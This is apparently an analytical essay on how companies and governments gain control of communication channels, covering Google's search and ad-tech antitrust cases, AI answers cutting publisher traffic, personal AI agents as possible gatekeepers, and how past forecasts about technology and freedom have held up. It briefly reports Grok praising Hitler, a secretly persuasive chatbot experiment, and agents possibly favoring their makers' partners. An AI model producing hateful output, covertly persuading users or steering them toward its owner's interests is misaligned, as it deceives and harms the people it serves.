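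Published rules for chatbots let outsiders compare a model's answers with what its developer promised. OpenAI has published such rules since 2024. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. Such refusals could restore some of the resistance that human employees once provided, if the training works and the company doesn't rewrite the document. But publication alone is a weak check. xAI was already publishing Grok's instructions when the chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025.

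Of the owners in these cases, only ByteDance lost control of its channel, and that took an act of Congress, which the Supreme Court upheld. Lawmakers wanted to remove a foreign owner, not to spread control among many people, so control of the feed passed from one small group to another.

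## Measurements of economic concentration

Google has led web search for more than fifteen years. It handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. A federal court held a ten-week trial on the reasons for its dominance, which makes search the best-documented case of a company gaining and keeping economic control of a communication system.

### What Google paid to be the default

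In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes his findings at length. The department, a party to the case, chose the quotations, but it says Google does not contest the facts about how its contracts kept rivals short of data.

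Google's share of American mobile searches was nearly 95%. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6% of all American searches and 1.3% of mobile searches.

A default search engine is the one a phone or browser uses unless someone changes the setting, which few people do. Google shared its advertising revenue with Apple, Samsung, wireless carriers and others in return for being the exclusive default. It paid them $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. These contracts covered the defaults used for about half of American searches. Another 20% went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves.

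Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. Mehta found that this money also discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's reply that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" the search engine that gave their users the best experience and earned them the most.

### Network effects, data and fees

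A service has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. In a messaging app, 10 users can form 45 pairs and 100 users can form 4,950, so a network ten times as large offers 110 times as many possible conversations. Counting pairs exaggerates the larger network's advantage, since most of those pairs will never want to talk.

Search engines benefit from size indirectly, through data. They record which results people click and how soon they come back to try another, which helps improve the ranking. A better ranking attracts more users and more advertising revenue, and the company can spend some of that revenue on the next contract to be the default search engine. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect.

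A dominant search engine can also charge more to the businesses that depend on it. Suppose a plumber makes $20,000 a year, before advertising costs, from customers who find her through search ads. A quarter of them would have found her anyway, so the ads are worth up to $15,000 to her. If a rival search engine could reach the same customers for $5,000, she would not pay much more than that. Without such a rival, the price can rise toward $15,000.

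Mehta found that Google had 88% of the market for search text ads, set prices without considering its competitors' prices, and often raised its prices by 5 to 15% at a time. Wiener worried about the cost of owning a newspaper or a radio station. A plumber can now publish a web page for almost nothing but may have to pay a great deal for anyone to find it.

A business's unpaid position in search results matters too. *An engine not a camera* (2024) reports an experiment on how much Google and Bing can steer visitors by rearranging results. Position had a larger effect when a search had many possible results, so a plumber in a big city probably depends on the ranking more than the only plumber in a small town.

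### Why people stay with Google

Google's share of web searches could be high because people prefer it or because they never try anything else. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separated these explanations with an experiment on 2,354 desktop users. A browser extension recorded their searches. At the start, 96% of participants used Google for most searches.

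| What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default search engine | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among those was still 46% after two months |

In the two-week group, about 19% of the Google users who got the offer ended up choosing Bing without being paid to (33% of 58%), compared with 1.2% of those who were only asked to choose. The difference comes from having used Bing, and two-thirds of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

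Of the people in the two-day group who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model of these choices to estimate the effects of different policies. If everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both search engines were, Bing's share would more than double, from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, so most of its lead reflects what people want.

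A screen that asks new Chrome users to pick a search engine would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share, because people would pick the one they know. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but it would leave many people with a search engine they like less, a loss the researchers value at $73 per person per year. A better policy in the model is to make Bing the default at first and show the choice screen later, which would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users no worse off on average.

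The experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder and Google's share is higher. The participants were richer and better educated than the average American. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

Allcott and colleagues also question how much the data matter. Using Bing's internal records, they estimated that access to Google's click data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. Each doubling of the data adds about the same small amount, so even an enormous advantage in data improves quality only modestly. They call this estimate more speculative than their other findings. The estimate is also for Bing, which already has far more data than a new company would, and Mehta found that even a little data can noticeably improve a very small search engine.

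### The search remedy and the appeals

The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for search defaults. In September 2025 he refused both requests, but he imposed other conditions:

- Google may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year and to set a different one in, for example, private browsing mode.
- Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its index of the web, along with some data about its users' searches.
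- It must also supply these competitors with search results for five years while they build their own systems.

Companies that make generative AI products can qualify too. The restrictions last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*.

If the experiment is right, sharing click data will do little for a rival as large as Bing, and Google can continue the payments that keep people from trying rivals. Mehta acknowledged that partners would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay more. He allowed the payments because a ban might hurt phone makers and browser companies, and he said he would reconsider if competition did not recover. Sharing search results may help a newcomer more than sharing click data, since the newcomer could offer decent answers from the first day, but it would still have to get people to try its service.

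Both sides have appealed in the case, which the government first brought in 2020. Google wants the court of appeals in Washington to overturn the ruling and the orders to share data and results. The federal and state governments want the ban on payments, but they have dropped their demand for the sale of Chrome. The states argue that without a ban, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

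### The machinery of online advertising

Google has also lost a case about advertising on other companies' websites. When someone opens a newspaper's web page, a program called an ad server offers the empty space for sale, an exchange runs an auction, and other programs bid on behalf of advertisers, all within a fraction of a second. Google owns major products at every stage.

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized ad servers and exchanges, though she rejected a similar claim about advertisers' tools. Google had 91% of the market for publishers' ad servers, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. Its exchange typically kept about 20% of each sale. A newspaper that sold $1 million of advertising through it would pay about $200,000 in fees, and halving the fee would leave the paper about $100,000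 more to spend on reporters.

The government wanted a breakup, but Brinkema refused to order one on 2 September 2026 (Axios, *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business*, 2026). During closing arguments, she had said that the industry changes rapidly and that nobody can be sure what it will look like in five years. She instead ordered Google to make its products work with competitors' products, share data and stop favoring itself in auctions. The Justice Department presents this as a victory in *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026). The order may help publishers, but courts will have to check for years whether Google is complying.

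By then, American agencies had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple were still to come. The research firm WARC estimated in 2025 that Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together received more than half of all advertising spending outside China. No single company has a monopoly on the overall advertising market, but newspapers compete with all three for the same advertisers.

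### AI answers and the publishers behind them

Search engines used to send most of their users to other people's websites. They now often answer questions with an AI-written summary at the top of the page, so the same company both selects the information users see and writes the answer.

The Social Science Research Council's *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* describes a report in which the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies, blames AI for a collapse in publishers' traffic and revenue. The Pew Research Center measured part of this effect by recording the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to search pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. When a page had a summary, they clicked on a link inside it in only 1% of visits.

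Every 1,000 Google searches lead to 150 visits to other websites when no summary appears and about 90 when one does, or 40% fewer. The summaries may not cause all of this difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, including simple ones that need no further reading. But publishers lose advertising revenue either way if people get the answer without visiting their sites.

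*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains why publishers are in a weak position. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Companies that collect and distribute information can keep most of its value, which leaves those who produce it with little reason to produce more. A newspaper that refuses to let an AI company use its work may achieve nothing, because the company can use another newspaper's account of the same event.

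Vincent and colleagues want publishers, researchers and others to bargain as a group, and want governments to make clear that this does not break antitrust law. Group bargaining would probably raise the price of information. It could also create new gatekeepers, as happened when members of the Associated Press shut out local competitors.

Chatbots were still a minor source of news in 2025. In that year's Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries and territories, 7% of all respondents and 15% of those under 25 used them for news each week. If each chatbot user also used three other sources, all chatbots together would have an attention share of 1.75%. By Prat's formula, they could at most turn a result of about 50.9% to 49.1% into a draw, and only if every chatbot company favored the same candidate. Chatbots' share has probably grown since then, and the survey figure leaves out people who read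 AI summaries in search results without thinking of them as chatbots.

### Personal agents as the next gatekeepers

An AI agent can act for its user, for example by booking a table or buying groceries. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, George Colville writes that all the major AI companies have released personal agents for the public since mid-2026. Colville (2026) summarizes a November report in which the Open Markets Institute argues that a few companies could use these agents to control what people buy, which news they receive and how they deal with public services.

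Businesses could then depend on agents even more than they depend on search engines. A search engine shows several plumbers, so the one in third place still gets some calls, but an agent told to book a plumber picks only one. Colville expects a dominant company to charge sellers high commissions, favor advertisers and use what it knows about each customer to set that customer's price.

Existing companies also have a head start. By Colville's count, Google's assistant draws on 29 Google products, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and Microsoft's draws on 18 of its own. Someone who has spent a year teaching an agent about her family, her diet and her bank would have to start again with a new one. This is a stronger reason to stay than most people have with a search engine, where Allcott and colleagues found that the effort of switching was negligible.

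*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) also predicts that the first successful agents will mostly belong to platform companies and serve their interests, partly because these companies can buy or obstruct new competitors. It says newcomers could displace the incumbents, but might then take over the same position. The paper's alternative is an agent advocate, which works for the user. Such an agent could weaken gatekeepers by checking a hundred shops, including those on page four of the search results, and would not be swayed by which search engine was the default.

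These are forecasts about products only a few months old. Nobody has yet measured how often people change agents or whether agents favor their makers' partners. The institute has also campaigned against these companies for years. Its argument is strongest on distribution, where the search case has already shown the effects of controlling defaults.

Agents also depend on the companies that supply their AI models, some of which sell competing products. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* warns that these suppliers can cut off a rival at will, and proposes rules requiring them to treat all customers equally. The European Union already has such rules for large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend them to generative AI.

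### Cheaper models and changing leaders

The market for AI models is much more competitive than the market for search. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than 1 cent in two. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, also finds that prices have fallen and that companies have repeatedly challenged one another for the lead. However, it sees serious risks to competition in the industry as a whole. In late October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first. Three weeks later, it ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI above Google's newest release.

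Open-weight models spread the technology further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many reasoning tests as a leading OpenAI model of the time. Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models are enough to spread power, because the best closed models may stay ahead and making money from an open model can still take a lot of capital.

A company with a good model also needs a way to reach users. Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and AI ranking system and could answer 60% of searches without outside help. It closed within four years of its launch, partly because it could not get efficient distribution. Even if its technology had cost a thirteenth as much, Neeva would still have needed people to find and try its search engine.

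ChatGPT is the best counterexample. OpenAI had no phone, browser or search engine to promote it when it came out in 2022, yet it had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. This suggests that a sufficiently new product can attract a huge audience without controlling the defaults. Mehta called generative AI a potential threat to Google's dominance, and he let Google keep paying for default placement partly because AI companies had strong finances.

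Social media also changed faster than the government expected. In November 2025 a judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, mainly because TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors to Facebook and Instagram. The agency has appealed (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

ChatGPT and TikTok each gave one more company control of a large communication channel. Falling costs make it easier to build an AI model, and several companies now compete to offer the best one. This reduces any single company's control, but it doesn't spread control to thousands of independent operators. That would require people to use many different services or run open models themselves, but most people choose whatever is convenient.

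### From market power to political influence

Rich companies can pay for political influence, but their spending is a poor measure of how much they get. Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the American federal government in 2024, a record for the company but less than 0.02% of its revenue. Google paid about a thousand times as much in 2021 to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. A company may lobby heavily because it is powerful or because lawmakers are threatening it, and wealthy companies in every industry lobby.

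A company that controls a channel can also use it to put its own case to the public. In January 2012 Google covered the logo on its American home page with a black box and linked to a petition against two copyright bills that would have affected search engines. Millions of people signed, and congressional leaders shelved both bills within days. Wikipedia closed its English site for a day and thousands of other websites joined the protest, so Google was not the only cause. Google also acted openly, and many of the signers would probably have opposed the bills anyway. But a company without such a channel could not have reached so many people at almost no cost.

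The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman drew a comparison with the railroads in *Prospect* in November 2026. In the late nineteenth century, many American farmers had only one railroad that could carry their crops to market, so it could charge them almost any price. Railroads also gave politicians free travel, and the Southern Pacific dominated California politics for decades. Congress began to regulate the industry in 1887 but did not give regulators effective power to set maximum rates until 1906. In 1910, California voters elected a governor who had campaigned against the Southern Pacific.

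The railroads therefore held political power for a long time, but not permanently. Unlike the owners of search engines or social networks, the railroads mostly did not control the channels their opponents used to organize.

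## How well the predictions have held up

Scoring a prediction fairly requires a dated text, an outcome that someone can check, and a deadline if the author gave one. Passages in Wiener or Mumford that seem to describe the present are easy to find but prove little about how well their predictions have held up.

Wiener's prediction that power always ends up with the most unscrupulous people is too vague to test, because a supporter can call any winner unscrupulous.

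Another mistake is to count only the predictions that came true. If a writer makes 20 predictions, each with a one in four chance of coming true, about five will come true by luck, and an admirer who quotes only those five can make the writer seem prescient. Critics can make the opposite mistake. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, cites 1984 and 2001 as reminders that dark predictions fail, but these are titles of works of fiction, and the dates were not meant as deadlines.

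A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If engineers say that a dam will burst and the town repairs it, the dam's survival doesn't show that the engineers were wrong. Anyone whose prediction failed can use this excuse, so it needs evidence that somebody acted on the warning. It is also more believable if similar disasters happened where nobody acted.

### The scorecard

In this table, a prediction is "partly right" if it came true for a different reason than the author gave, or if the author's reasoning held up but the predicted outcome did not happen.

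| Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1948: rising costs and the pursuit of profit leave the media to a few rich owners | None | Publishing became cheap, but rich owners hold many of the largest channels | Partly right |
| Dubarle, 1948: a governing machine is possible, but not soon | None | No state has one | Right about "not soon", otherwise open |
| Wiener, 1950: automatic factories end repetitive factory labor | 10 to 20 years | The machines arrived, but the labor continued | Mostly wrong |
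| Wiener, 1950: unemployment far worse than in the 1930s | Same period | It has never come close | Wrong |
| Nora and Minc, 1978: IBM runs a network that gives it a share in governing the world | "Soon" | IBM sold its networks | Partly right |
| Pool, 1983: freedom depends on dispersed networks and good law | None | Governments control monopolized networks more easily | Mostly right |
| Barlow, 1996: governments fail to control the internet | After "a short time" | Many control it | Wrong |
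| Clinton, 2000: phones and modems spread liberty in China | None | China remains one of the least free countries | Wrong so far |
| Wu, 2010: open media close, and closed ones eventually open | None | Fits most outcomes | Too flexible to score |
| Harari, 2018: AI may give dictatorships the advantage | This century | No clear evidence yet | Too early |

Four of these predictions had deadlines that have passed, and none came true in time. The others may look better partly because a prediction without a deadline can stay open indefinitely. The table also doesn't measure how often such writers are right, because it includes only famous ones and people tend to forget the rest.

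### Jobs since 1950

Wiener predicted that automatic factories would become common between about 1960 and 1970. The machines appeared roughly on schedule. A computer began controlling part of a Texaco refinery in Texas in 1959, and General Motors installed an industrial robot in 1961. But American factories employed more people in 1970 than in 1950, so demand for repetitive labor had not come to the abrupt end he expected.

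Wiener's forecast about unemployment did not come true. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024), the highest annual unemployment rate between 1947 and 1969 is 6.8%, in 1958. The rate was 5.2% in 1964, when Wiener called the unemployment he had forecast "no longer conjectural", and it had fallen to 3.5% by 1969.

Unemployment later rose higher, reaching 10.8% at the end of 1982, according to Rosnick's *The Adult Recession* (2010). *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19* (Carter, Nicchitta and Nyhof, 2021) gives 14.8% for April 2020, the highest rate since the data begin in 1948. The pandemic, not automation, caused that peak. Unemployment during the Great Depression peaked at an estimated 24.9% in 1933, according to RealPage's *US Unemployment Surpasses Post War Peak*.

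The figures for the 1930s are less reliable than the later ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics developed its estimates for that decade only in 1945 and later revised them, as Lebergott explains in *Labor Force, Employment, and Unemployment, 1929-39*. The estimates also include people in government relief jobs as unemployed. Counting them as employed would lower the figures, but the 1933 peak would still be well above any month since.

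American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers cut jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that they cut 6,000, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. The official rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, so it could hide some of what Wiener feared.

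The American labor force is roughly 170 million people, so even if all of the million people missing from it wanted jobs, counting them would raise the unemployment rate to only about 4.6%, far below the level of a depression. Some of the decline in the labor force probably has nothing to do with machines. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with almost no net immigration, even slow job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

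AI systems can do far more paid work than they could a year ago. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

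Anthropic published that result in the same month the jobs data cover. Companies need time to reorganize around a new tool, so the data could hardly show how the model will affect employment. Freelance projects done on a computer are also only a small part of all work, and a system that fails on more than half of them still needs someone to check its results.

Wiener wrongly assumed that people who lost their tasks to machines would find no other work. For seventy years most of them did, because machines could do only some kinds of work. That record is weaker evidence about machines that can also do most of the jobs a displaced worker might move to. An updated version of his forecast would need a new number and date, such as American unemployment above 25% before 2040.

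The failure of this forecast does little to weaken Wiener's warning about communication. Google came to dominate search without mass unemployment, so the warning doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Rich owners and machines that are no longer crude

Wiener expected the rising cost of publishing to leave fewer outlets. This was a fair description of American city newspapers for several decades, until the internet made publishing almost free and outlets multiplied. Attracting an audience is now the expensive part. Google, for example, pays to be the default search engine.

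Norbert Wiener was right that rich people would own many of the largest channels, but this took little foresight because they already did in 1948. His claim that the media attract people who want power was more interesting. Musk's purchase of Twitter fits it fairly well. Berlusconi is a weaker example than he seems, because he built his television network about a decade before he entered politics.

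Dubarle gave two reasons why a governing machine was not close. One was the huge volume of information it would need, which is a much smaller problem for today's computers. The other was that people change how they react, which is still a problem. Chinese police can use facial recognition to reduce protests, but that is a far narrower task than predicting and steering a whole society.

Wiener offered the reassurance that machines were too crude to dominate anyone. This was true in 1950, but machines are no longer so crude. Ranking software adapts to each user, chatbots have out-argued champion debaters, and the systems in the Remote Labor Index complete varied projects that nobody programmed them to do.

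Such machines may still not give their owners control over everyone else. In the experiment with a secretly persuasive chatbot, eight weeks of effort changed opinion very little, and owners also face rivals, courts and users who leave. But these constraints restrict what owners can do with the machines, whereas Wiener relied on a limit in the machines themselves that has largely gone.

### The wrong company, and a cycle without dates

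Nora and Minc were right about IBM's plans. Its joint venture, Satellite Business Systems, launched a satellite in 1980. But the partners sold the business to the telephone company MCI within a few years, and in the late 1990s IBM sold its global data network to AT&T. The internet's protocols, which no company owns, became the common standard instead of IBM's.

Competition and the spread of the internet explain IBM's failure to dominate networks better than the two French officials' warning does. The officials could argue that their warning worked, since European governments did support common protocols, but IBM also failed in the United States, where no one was following their advice.

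The reasoning about networks behind these predictions has held up better than the choice of IBM as the company to watch. SpaceX fits the description more closely than IBM ever did, because it owns its satellites and Elon Musk's decision about Starlink coverage near Crimea affected the war in Ukraine.

Wu's Cycle is difficult to score because he didn't say how long its stages last. Search and social media became more closed after he wrote, as he would have expected. Since then, TikTok and ChatGPT have attracted enormous audiences, and a judge has ordered Google to share data with competitors. These changes may mark the start of the Cycle's next open stage.

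A time limit would make Wu's theory testable, but the result depends heavily on the limit. If a dominant company had to lose its position within 50 years, AT&T and the Associated Press would count against the theory, because both lasted longer. With a limit of 80 years, both would fit, but nobody could judge Google's case until the 2080s.

### Liberty by modem

Barlow conceded that governments' border controls might work for a short time. Thirty years later, *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that internet freedom has declined for the 16th year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it covers and improved in 8.

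Barlow listed Russia among the countries with "guard posts". In September 2025, Russia created a register of approved services that providers should keep available during shutdowns, including state media and a state-owned messaging app. In March 2026, Moscow went 19 days with restricted mobile internet. Barlow was right that copying would cost almost nothing, but a government doesn't need to prevent copying if it can cut the connection.

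In the only numerical forecast in his speech, Clinton expected China to pass 20 million internet addresses in 2000. Official Chinese figures show about 22.5 million users by the end of that year. But the liberty he predicted did not follow. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives China 9 out of 100 points for political rights and civil liberties.

Clinton had some reason for optimism. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings of democracy from thousands of scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares each country with its own record ten years earlier:

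| Freedom of expression | Countries improving | Countries declining |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2000 | 52 | 5 |
| 2015 to 2025 | 11 | 44 |

He extrapolated from a real trend that later reversed. People were slow to change their minds after the reversal. In *Freedom on the Net 2025*, Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) recall "widespread optimism" about information technology and democracy when their project started in 2011.

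Making an optimistic prediction can also make it less likely to come true. A government that hears an American president say the internet will free its citizens has a good reason to build better filters. However, China had started on its controls before Clinton's speech, so the speech can't explain much of what China did.

Pool did better than either of them because his prediction was conditional. He thought central control was more likely when one organization monopolized a network. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president ordered all internet providers to send their international traffic through a single company, which the state had nationalized that month. This makes it much easier for the government to watch and block what people read.

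His main fear, that American lawmakers would regulate electronic text like broadcasting, has mostly not come true. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that online speech has stronger protection than broadcasting. But the dispute continues. By June 2026, 19 states had passed laws requiring age checks for social media, according to Vesteinsson, and lawsuits had paused most of them.

Pool's conditions did not prevent private concentration. Anyone can publish on the internet, and its networks connect with one another, but most Americans use one company's search engine.

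### Whether AI has helped dictatorships

Harari wrote that central control "may" become an advantage this century. His prediction can't be proved wrong before 2100, or even then, because he only wrote "may". Some recent figures seem at first to support him. Nord and colleagues calculate that the average level of democracy, weighted towards richer economies, has fallen by more than 36% since 2000 and is at its lowest in over 50 years.

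That average can fall because less democratic countries gain a larger share of the economy or because countries become less democratic. Suppose a democracy that scores 0.8 and a dictatorship that scores 0.2 have economies of equal size, so the average is 0.5. If the dictatorship grows until it has 60% of the combined economy, the average falls to 0.44. It also falls to 0.44 if neither economy grows but the democracy's score drops to 0.68. Only the first case would suggest that dictatorship has become more efficient.

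Since 2000, China has grown and some large democracies have become less democratic, and both changes have contributed to the decline. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in 2025 to the United States. China's growth began long before modern AI, so even the part of the decline it caused is poor evidence for Harari's prediction. A better test would compare how well democracies and dictatorships with similar AI systems make decisions, but nobody has done this convincingly.

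### Lloyd on Wiener

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2019) called *The Human Use of Human Beings* "a remarkably prescient book, and remarkably wrong" in *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*. He explains both judgments in a longer excerpt from the essay, *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* (Lloyd, 2019).

Lloyd credits Wiener with seeing that information and feedback are central to machines, bodies and societies when the first digital computers had just appeared. He also traces today's neural networks partly to work that Wiener encouraged. But Wiener did not foresee the enormous growth in computing power. He expected chess computers to look two or three moves ahead, and within half a century one had beaten the world champion.

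Lloyd's other criticism, which matters more for the concentration of power, is that Wiener focused so much on control that he couldn't foresee innovation coming from below. The early internet and the hobbyists in Wu's account of new media support this criticism. But a project that starts from below can grow into a powerful company, as Google did after beginning as a student project.

Lloyd also notes that Wiener's predictions of disaster for the late twentieth century are almost identical to current predictions for the late twenty-first. This is a reason to be suspicious of such predictions, since a forecast can never be proved wrong if its date keeps moving. It doesn't refute them, though, because a real danger can arrive later than predicted.

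Lloyd's lesson for AI from Wiener's errors was not to overestimate the power of information processing. Wiener had underestimated computers, so the lesson could just as easily have been the opposite. Lloyd wrote that "education is as hard and slow for computers as it is for teenagers", a poor description of AI systems whose scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

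### Pinker's argument that norms matter more

Pinker accepts much of what Wiener wrote about feedback, but he thinks Wiener's fear of machines conflicts with Wiener's own defense of open societies, because a society where information flows freely can notice when a technology does harm and correct it. He claims that differences in norms and institutions, rather than technology, explain almost all the variation in freedom of thought over time and between countries.

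His historical comparison begins with the era of quill pens, when authorities burned heretics and jailed or guillotined Enlightenment thinkers. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifism during the First World War, when the most advanced medium was the wireless. In the 1950s, when a computer filled a room, hundreds of liberal American writers and scholars suffered professionally for their opinions. By 2019, television comedians were insulting the president every night.

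Pinker also compares countries. Western countries with the most advanced technology get the best scores for democracy and human rights, while many technologically backward dictatorships get the worst. He adds that dictators have never needed advanced technology to find dissidents, because dissidents have to spread their message to be influential, and the people they spread it to can lead the police back to them.

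He also points out that rich democracies could have put a government camera in every bar and bedroom but haven't. He remembers the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum telling his class in 1976 not to work on speech recognition, because government surveillance was its only conceivable use. Millions of people now dictate messages to their phones, so Weizenbaum was wrong that it had no other use, though governments may still use it for surveillance.

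### Problems with the comparisons

Pinker's history leaves out the worst cases, such as Nazi Germany, which had radio, film and punched-card machines and was far more repressive than the German states of the eighteenth century. His examples therefore can't show that technology hardly matters, although radio may not have caused the repression.

The comparison between countries has a different problem, because rich democracies tend to adopt new technology first and their high scores could hide any harm it does. Suppose surveillance software takes 10 points off any country's score. If a rich democracy that would have scored 90 buys it and a poor dictatorship that scores 20 can't afford it, the democracy still looks much freer, at 80 to 20.

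This pattern also weakens as dictatorships get richer. China has some of the world's most advanced surveillance technology and a score of 9. Saudi Arabia, which can afford similar technology, is among V-Dem's lowest-rated countries.

Technology could also have different effects under different governments. These scores are invented:

| | Little technology | Advanced technology |
|---|---|---|
| Free institutions | 85 | 90 |
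| Authoritarian institutions | 30 | 10 |

On average, institutions make a difference of 67.5 points and technology only 7.5, so Pinker would be right that institutions explain most of the variation. But in the authoritarian country, technology has removed two-thirds of the freedom people had left. The study of Chinese police and facial recognition is evidence of this kind of effect because it compares places with more and less of the technology under the same national government.

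### Twenty years of falling scores

Freedom has declined since 2005, as the internet and smartphones have spread. In Freedom House's ratings, more countries have lost points than gained them in each of the past 20 years. *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 21% of the world's people live in countries Freedom House rates Free, down from 46% two decades ago. V-Dem puts the share living in democracies at 26%, down from 50% in 2005.

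These totals overstate how many countries have changed. India has about 18% of the world's population, and Freedom House downgraded it from Free to Partly Free in its 2020 ratings. That decision accounts for most of the fall from 46% to 21% in the share of people living in Free countries. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 still are. The average country's V-Dem score has fallen only about 10% since its peak in 2012.

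Freedom scores have declined unevenly in the West, the subject of Pinker's comparison over time. Since 2005, the average score of European Union countries has fallen from 94 to 90, and that of the United States from 93 to 81. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) notes that this is the lowest US score since the 100-point scale began in 2002.

V-Dem gives a harsher assessment, with its score for the United States falling by 24% in 2025 alone and the country dropping from 20th to 51st out of 179, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026). Both organizations rely largely on expert judgment, and the size of their disagreement is a reason not to take any single number too seriously, but both report a decline.

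The causes Freedom House gives mostly support Pinker. It blames wars, coups, elected leaders who attack democratic institutions, and crackdowns by authoritarian governments. For the United States in 2025, it lists a paralyzed Congress, a president claiming more power, pressure on free expression, and weaker rules against corruption. None of these is a technology, and American technology did not change enough in one year to explain such a sudden drop.

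Evidence from countries where freedom increased also supports him. Bangladesh had the largest improvement in internet freedom for the second year running after protesters removed Sheikh Hasina, and the Gambia has improved steadily since its own repressive ruler lost power almost a decade ago. In both countries, the government changed while people kept their phones and networks.

Pinker wrote that he lost no sleep over advances in the internet, video or AI, because liberal norms and institutions were strong enough to tame them. That reassurance has therefore held up less well than his explanation that institutions decide how governments use technology. If that explanation is right, weaker institutions are a reason to worry about how governments will use powerful technology. Media freedom and personal expression are among the freedoms that have declined most in Freedom House's data.

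### The argument without its claims about AI

The part of Pinker's essay about AI itself is out of date. He wrote that AI systems worked only on narrow problems that required no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning", and that each was an "idiot savant" with little ability to handle anything new. A system that can complete two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects doesn't fit this description.

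Most of Pinker's argument about norms doesn't depend on whether computers can reason. Russell's imprisonment and Bangladesh's recovery, for example, are evidence about institutions either way. But Pinker gives two reasons why democratic governments don't watch everyone. They lack the will, which is a matter of norms, and they lack the means to impose surveillance on people who are used to saying what they like, which is only partly a matter of norms.

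Better AI weakens one check on mass surveillance, the need for many human listeners. Suppose a government wants to listen to one hour of conversation a day from each of a million people. With human listeners working eight-hour shifts, it would need 125,000 of them every day, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist. With software that understands speech, it would need only a small technical staff, though it would still have to get past courts, legislators and voters.

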